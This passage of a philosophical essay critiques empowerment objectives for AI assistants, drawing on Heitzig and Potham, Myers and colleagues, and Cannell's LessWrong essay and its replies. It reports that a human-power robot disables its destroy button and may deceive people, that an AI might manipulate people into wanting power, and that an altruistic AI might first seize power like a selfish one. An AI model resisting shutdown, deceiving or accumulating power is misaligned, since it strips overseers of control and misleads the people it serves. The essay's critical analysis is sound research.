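The results show that the same measure can produce domination, cooperation or help, depending on the agents' strength and on whose empowerment each one maximises. The model is less suited to predicting what a person can do alongside a robot. It calculates interference as if agents acted to convey as much information as possible, but a person with regular habits would disturb the robot much less. Like Salge and Polani's calculation, the model also fixes each sequence of actions in advance, so it can't represent a robot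 that responds to the person.

In a further simulation, 99 agents maximised the empowerment of one leader. The leader's empowerment rose. The 99 agents all moved in the same direction and the leader moved in the opposite one. The 99 gave up their own freedom of direction so that the leader could differ from them. If they were people, an assistant with this objective would give no weight to their loss.

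## Whether duties follow from the objective

Guckelsberger and colleagues wrote down three duties for a game companion and then looked for an objective that would lead it to fulfil them. A more ambitious approach is to choose the objective first and let the duties follow from it. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham claim something close to this for accepting correction, following social norms and making commitments. If they are right, designers would not need to write a complete list of what an assistant should do, which is probably impossible.

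No paper sets out the whole argument, but it seems to have three premises and a conclusion:

1. People benefit from having control over what happens to them.
2. An assistant ought to benefit the people it serves.
3. The objective measures their control.
4. Therefore an assistant that maximises the objective does what an assistant ought to do.

The duty enters with premise 2. A formula can measure how much control somebody has, but it can't show that anyone ought to increase it. At best, then, the argument turns one general duty that people already accept into many specific ones. (Since nobody can sensibly blame a machine, "ought" here means that its designers ought to make it behave this way.)

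The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. People benefit from food, but not from as much food as possible, and the same may be true of control. An assistant may also have duties other than benefiting its user, such as being honest and not harming others.

### Control as a benefit

People can get what they want without controlling whether they get it. In a discussion of Amartya Sen's work on liberty, Pettit (2001) describes two senses in which a person can be decisive between A and B. In the stronger sense, the person can choose between them, while in the weaker sense, the outcome only has to depend on what they would have chosen. A diner who orders soup is decisive in both senses. If the waiter takes no orders but knows the diner's tastes and brings soup, the diner is decisive only in the weaker sense.

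An assistant that infers goals correctly is like a waiter who always brings what the diner wants without asking. An empowerment objective assigns no value to this service, because the diner takes no action that affects the meal. If people care only about the meal, an assistant that maximises empowerment is no better for them than this waiter. Any advantage it has must come from the mistakes that goal inference makes in practice, or from some value in choosing for oneself.

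Whether choosing has such value is disputed. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson argues that five conditions should hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, and that they can't all hold together. If he is right, control is valuable only for what people do with it, and premise 1 is true only to the extent that more control gets people more of what they want. Myers and colleagues already judge empowerment by that standard in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They write that an empowerment objective should enable people to better achieve their goals to be safe and effective, so they looked for a theorem connecting empowerment to reward.

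### Counting options

Having more control usually means having more options, so premise 1 depends on whether more options are better. Economists have their own literature on this. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, ranked sets of options by how much freedom they give the person choosing. They began with three axioms:

1. Any two sets with one option each give the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
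2. Two different options give more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

Only one ranking satisfies all three:

$$A\succeq B\iff |A|\ge|B|$$

Here A ≽ B means that A gives at least as much freedom as B, and |A| is the number of options in A. The proof starts from axiom 1, by which tea alone gives as much freedom as coffee alone. By axiom 3, tea or juice then gives as much freedom as coffee or juice, and repeated swaps show that all sets of the same size give equal freedom. By axiom 2, tea or coffee gives more freedom than tea alone. Adding juice to both shows that three options give more freedom than two, and the same step extends to larger sets. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the rule naive.

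Empowerment ranks situations by their number of options when every option reliably leads to an outcome that the person can distinguish. Franzmeyer and colleagues' discrete choice is itself a count. Heitzig and Potham's individual power also ranks situations by counting when every goal is either certain or impossible. Three of their axioms resemble Pattanaik and Xu's: goals are interchangeable, power rises when any goal becomes more attainable, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher. Objections to counting therefore also apply to these measures.

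Sen objected that counting ignores how good the options are. Someone choosing among three options they find dreadful seems to have less freedom than someone choosing among three they find excellent. Another well-known objection is to axiom 3. Suppose one traveller can only take a train and another can only drive a blue car. If both can then also drive a red car, the axiom implies that they still have equal freedom, although the first can choose between two ways of travelling and the second only between two colours. The goal list with a hundred wall colours and one dinner has the same fault.

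One could instead rank sets by their best option. The table applies both rules to three menus, with invented scores out of 10 for how much a diner would enjoy the best meal on each.

| Menu | Options | Empowerment (bits) | Value of the best meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One excellent meal | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| One excellent meal and one good one | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Four dreadful meals | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Counting the meals on each menu ranks the dreadful menu highest. Judging each menu by its best meal ranks the dreadful one lowest, but it ranks the other two equally, so being able to choose a meal is worth no more than having a waiter who correctly guesses what the diner wants. Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing* examines both approaches and ways of combining them. But any rule that uses the diner's preferences requires the assistant to know something about them, which empowerment was meant to make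 unnecessary.

A possible compromise is to count only the options that some reasonable person might prefer to the others. This resembles one of Gustafsson's conditions, that freedom of choice has some intrinsic value when rational people may differ about which option is best. The assistant wouldn't need to know an individual's tastes, but somebody would still have to decide what a reasonable person might prefer, which is a value judgement.

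### People who choose to have less control

Myers and colleagues cite having a child as an example of something people want that reduces their options. Suppose each member of a couple has 3 bits of control without a child and 2 bits with one, and the child will have 3 bits. Whether the objective favors having the child then depends on how the assistant combines these figures.

| What the assistant maximises | Without a child | With a child |
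|---|---|---|
| Sum of the couple's control | 6 | 4 |
| Sum of everybody's control | 6 | 7 |
| Inequality-averse aggregate (ξ = 1) | 2 | 0.68 |

An assistant has a reason to discourage the couple from having a child under the first rule and to encourage them under the second. Under the aggregate, it again has a reason to discourage them, because each additional person increases the sum, and a larger sum means a lower aggregate. Even if the parents lost no control, the aggregate would fall from 2 to 1.42 bits. A longer horizon might change the figures, since children also open up possibilities for their parents later. But none of the three rules takes into account whether the couple want a child, which most people would think settles the matter.

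People also limit their own options on purpose. Suppose someone who is trying to stop drinking asks a household robot to lock the drinks cupboard every evening. At noon, the offer of a lock adds to their control, because they can choose between an evening with access to the cupboard and one without. By the evening, the lock only removes an option, so a robot that recalculates then has a reason to unlock the cupboard.

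Allowing for human weakness does not necessarily help. With the cupboard open, suppose the person would always succeed if their goal were to drink, but only 30% of the time if it were to stay sober. With ζ = 2, their individual power is log₂(1² + 0.3²) = 0.12 bits. With the cupboard locked, they are certain to stay sober and unable to drink, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits, so the robot leaves it open. It would lock the cupboard only if drinking reduced the person's later power by enough, and it would then do so whether or not they had asked.

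A binding promise from the robot at noon would solve this. Heitzig and Potham showed that a robot's promises can add to people's power, but the robot in their proof makes whichever promises give it the highest score. The drinker needs a robot that keeps a promise because the drinker asked for it.

A milder case is a user who wants fewer choices, such as someone who asks an assistant to pick their pension fund. The assistant can do this without reducing their channel capacity, as long as they can still switch to any other fund, but it has no reason to make the effort. The human-power objective limits the length of menus because people choose wrongly from long ones, but neither it nor channel capacity accounts for how tiresome choosing is. Effective empowerment suits this user worst. If they accept whatever the assistant picks, their actions convey no information, so an assistant that maximised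 effective empowerment would have a reason to make them choose.

These people do value control, and they are exercising it when they choose to give some of it up. But under an objective that always rises with the number of options, that choice lowers the score.

### The moral case for empowering people

Premise 2 has support from several ethical traditions. Heitzig and Potham write that a duty to empower others, especially those with little power, can be defended on consequentialist, deontological and virtue-ethical grounds. They cite Sen, Thomas Hill and Martha Nussbaum, respectively, but don't set out the arguments. The three traditions agree on the general duty but would differ on what it requires.

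A consequentialist judges actions by their results. Sen judges a society by the freedoms that people have reason to value, so his approach supports giving people valuable options but gives little support to counting them. A deontologist holds that some acts are required or forbidden whatever their results. Hill works in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, which requires respect for people as beings who set their own ends. That respect is a good reason to help people pursue their ends, and also a reason never to deceive two people into cooperating, which the human-power robot would do to raise the aggregate.

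Virtue ethics starts from good character and a good life. Nussbaum's version, which draws on Aristotle, asks what people need to be capable of to live well. Answering that requires a list of important capabilities. Heitzig and Potham decided against using one because they think such lists are hard to compile and a robot would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply them. All three authors can therefore support a duty to empower people without supporting maximising any particular number of bits.

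In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues write that a good parent empowers a child to make decisions that matter and to flourish, rather than dictating the best outcome. The comparison is attractive, but good parents also forbid things, and they care about what sort of person the child becomes as well as how much the child can influence. An assistant for adults should presumably forbid less than a parent does, but a designer can't tell from the comparison how much less.

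### Deriving a duty and reproducing one

Premise 3 is true only for particular choices of sensors, horizon and possible goals. Designers make those choices, so it is hard to tell whether a duty follows from the objective or whether they adjusted the objective until it implied the duty.

A duty follows from an objective if the objective was chosen on other grounds and turns out to require the duty. Guckelsberger and colleagues instead started with the duties, then tuned the weights and repaired the formula until the companion fulfilled them. For three duties, they could adjust at least four numbers: two ratios between the weights, the horizon and the threshold for trust. They also chose what each character could sense. With that much freedom, it is not surprising that some setting worked. Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment in 2005 as an alternative to designing and tweaking a utility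 function for each case, but tuning the weights brings back some of that work.

Reproducing duties is still useful, because a single setting of the weights produced behaviour that would have taken several rules to script. Stronger evidence would require the designers to fix every parameter, then test the companion in a game they had never seen, with independent players judging whether it had done its duty. The Aalto thesis came closest to such a test, but supportive behaviour did not emerge in it.

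Heitzig and Potham's objective is a more mixed case. They build in protection for the weakest people by demanding strong inequality aversion, because human disempowerment is their main worry. But no axiom mentions the robot's requests for confirmation, which arise because the people in the model make mistakes.

The same may be true of social norms, although Heitzig and Potham only hypothesize this and don't analyze it formally. If everybody expects others to keep left on a busy staircase, a robot that keeps right will disrupt their plans. Keeping left gives people more power, so the objective would lead the robot to do so without a programmed rule about staircases. But this reasoning covers only norms that help people reach their goals.

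The unwelcome results are better evidence that behaviour really follows from the objective, because nobody would have put them in on purpose. The human-power robot usually disables its destroy button, and it may deceive people. Heitzig and Potham point out that it does these things only when they increase aggregate human power as the objective measures it, and they conclude that it is unclear whether the behaviour is undesirable. This seems to me the weakest step in their case, because it makes the objective the standard of right behaviour. Nothing the robot did could then count against the objective, and it would be nearly trivial to claim that the objective leads to desirable behaviour. If people instead judge the robot by a duty they already accept, such as honesty, that duty comes from outside the objective. The penalty Heitzig and Potham suggest for false beliefs fits this second view.

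### Cannell's proposal and the replies to it

The boldest case for the derivation comes from Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong in 2022. He begins with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as knowledge, wealth and staying alive. If control helps with nearly every long-term goal, a powerful AI could serve people well without learning a detailed model of their values. In the discussion below the essay, he puts this roughly as follows:

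$$\arg\max\sum_{t}\beta^tP(w_t)\;\approx\;\arg\max\sum_{t}\beta^tV(w_t)\qquad\text{as }\beta\to1$$

Here w_t is the state of the world at time t, P is how much power a person has in that state, and V is how much they value that state. The closer β is to 1, the more the distant future counts. The claim is that, for somebody who cares enough about the distant future, the plan that gives them the most power is nearly the same as the plan they would value most. Cannell says this holds for a wide class of values, though he accepts that there are exceptions.

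Charlie Steiner replied that an AI with this objective would oppose people using their power, because using power means spending some of it. He compared human values to rivers that run into the same ocean, where nobody can tell which river the water came from. He argued that the AI would ideally persuade or alter people until they wanted only power. Cannell answered that control and value diverge mainly in the short term. He would use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, which explains the "almost" in his title.

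Steiner's argument seems stronger. Saving money is a sensible first step towards many goals, but somebody who saves until they die has not achieved them. Convergence makes the early parts of different plans similar, but we can infer much less from it about how the plans should end. Cannell relies on this himself when he warns that selfish and altruistic AIs would behave alike at first and diverge later. Another commenter added that the values that differ most from a desire for power are the ones that determine whether the future is worth having.

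That commenter also asked how the formula could distinguish between two cases. In one, the AI gathers resources on Monday and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing the person into being hungrier for power, so that from Tuesday they gather more resources themselves. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would find it more effective to create the wealth itself. He may be right, but this would protect people from manipulation only while manipulation was inefficient, whereas a duty not to manipulate them would apply even if manipulation worked well.

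In a more technical part of the essay, Cannell argues that an altruistic AI need differ from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximises. Cannell says that at least one of four claims must be true: this one, that instrumental convergence is false, that empowerment is not useful as a motive for advanced AI, or that such AI will not model itself and others. One reader objected that all four could be false, which looks correct. An AI might understand people and find power useful but have acquired a very different aim from its training, such as winning at chess.

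The hardest case in the discussion came from the commenter JenniferRM, who imagined wanting to die after 500 years of a full life and predicted that the AI would object. Cannell agreed that an AI maximising that one person's empowerment would oppose this. He thinks an ideally aligned AI would prevent suicide too, since people who want to die are usually suffering in ways it could relieve. His example is a man made suicidal by a brain tumour, whose earlier self would have wanted to be cured. The argument is convincing for this man but less convincing when applied to everyone, and another commenter pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia.

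JenniferRM proposed that the AI offer help and act only with the person's permission. The same rule would deal with the couple and the locked cupboard. But it has to be added to the objective, and an AI that still maximised empowerment would have a reason to press people for consent.

Other, less extreme examples in the discussion were tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree. Both groups want to commit themselves to something, even though it reduces their options. Cannell said that the tourists are exchanging money for knowledge and a good story to tell, which are also forms of empowerment. But if any loss of control can count as a gain in some other kind of empowerment, it is hard to see what could show that people do not always want more empowerment.

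### A default, a limit, or one aim among several

Empowerment is easier to defend when it has a smaller job. It could, for example, be what an assistant falls back on when it doesn't know what somebody wants. Suppose an assistant can open two doors for a person, or take them directly through one of them. Arriving by the direct route is worth 10 to the person if it is the right room and nothing if it is the wrong one. Opening both doors is worth 8, because it takes longer. If the assistant is confident of its guess with probability q, guessing is better only when

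$$10q>8$$

or when q is above 80%. If a wrong guess did harm worth −10, the threshold would rise to 90%. Below the threshold, the assistant should keep both options open.

This defence doesn't require premise 1 to be true in general. Keeping options open protects people when the assistant doesn't know what they want, and it matters less once they have said so clearly. Because the couple have told the assistant that they want a child, the reason for keeping their options open no longer applies.

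Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot serve its principal without letting human power fall. The same constraint could be applied to any other aim. A robot under this constraint would have no incentive to pile up options that nobody uses. They warn that there may be no available action that satisfies the constraint, which could easily happen if, say, a person was losing power through illness whatever the robot did. Taken literally, the constraint would also require the robot to stop people from giving away their savings. The designer would have to restrict it to losses that the robot causes, but the power measure doesn't record who caused a loss.

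The remaining option is to combine empowerment with goals the assistant has been given or learned. Du and colleagues did this in Lunar Lander, where too much weight on empowerment made the copilot hover. One of Cannell's critics cited this as evidence that human empowerment is not safe to maximise. Cannell answered that hovering is best only over a short horizon, and that landing would give more control if the lander could run out of fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead after landing. The critic replied that choosing the horizon is difficult.

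I find all three uses more convincing than the derivation. To decide when human control should not take priority, each also relies on something other than the empowerment score: what the person has said, who caused the loss, or a second set of goals.

### Where duties conflict

An assistant that ought to both protect people and respect their choices needs a way to decide how much danger to let them accept. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to compare the power a dangerous thing gives someone now with the power they might lose through it later. The robot would provide the thing only if it thought the person would most probably not be harmed.

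In an invented example of what "most probably" can mean, climbing equipment would raise a person's attainable goals from 100 to 200, but each time step would carry some chance of a fatal fall. With the robot's discount factor at 0.99 and ξ, η and ρ all at 1, the robot provides the equipment only if that chance is below about 1 in 20,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, it accepts a chance of up to about 1 in 1,800. The discount factor, a seemingly technical setting, thus determines how much risk an adult may take, and the climber's own view of the risk doesn't enter the calculation.

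Helping one person can also endanger another. Heitzig and Potham think that their robot would be even more reluctant to provide the means of harming others, because it is averse to inequality. This is probably true when the robot expects the person to use them. If it doesn't, the means add to the person's power, because the possible goals cover every state of the world, including those in which somebody has been robbed. For example, a key to a neighbour's house would give a person more power, and would not reduce the neighbour's power if the robot was sure that the person would never use it. Most neighbours would still object to the person having the key. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the idea of minimal individual rights can justify their strong protection of the least powerful. But their formula protects an amount of power, whereas a right usually protects something specific, such as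 one's own home.

The assistant's own control raises a different problem. Under the 2016 duties, the companion should survive so that it can help the player later. If that is the only reason, its control should have no value once it can no longer help, yet the weighted sum gives it the same weight until the end of the game. The separate term for the companion's control is best understood as a rough substitute for a longer horizon, which Salge and Polani conjecture would make the term unnecessary. An objective that includes only people's power avoids the problem in theory. In practice, Cannell expects an altruistic AI to begin by gaining power for itself, as a selfish one would, and he admits that people would find it very hard to tell the two apart. He hopes that the altruistic AI would eventually hand over its computing resources and have no further reason to exist. Someone who thinks AI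 systems have interests of their own would object to that, but would need an argument about moral status, which empowerment cannot provide.

Finally, the designer has to decide which agents the AI should help. Cannell suggests that an AI might extend its help to animals and perhaps even to the dead, depending on how broadly it recognises agents, and he thinks a broad view would hold up better over time. One commenter could not think how to begin empowering a pet turtle, even with a trillion dollars to spend. Cannell also accepts that an AI serving a narrow group of people might try to end reproduction.

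Under the inequality-averse aggregate, the decision about whom to count affects even people whose status nobody doubts. If a robot chooses between two actions that permanently leave the sum over everyone's disempowerment at 0.25 or 0.5, the better action scores one bit higher, and with β_r = 5 the robot takes it 97% of the time. If the robot also counts a patient in a permanent coma, who has 0 bits of empowerment and adds 1 to the sum either way, the sums become 1.25 and 1.5. The difference shrinks to 0.26 bits, and the robot takes the better action only 71% of the time. Neither action affects the patient, but including them makes the robot less careful with everybody else. The designer could raise β_r to compensate or leave the patient out, but would need a reason other than the objective to do either.
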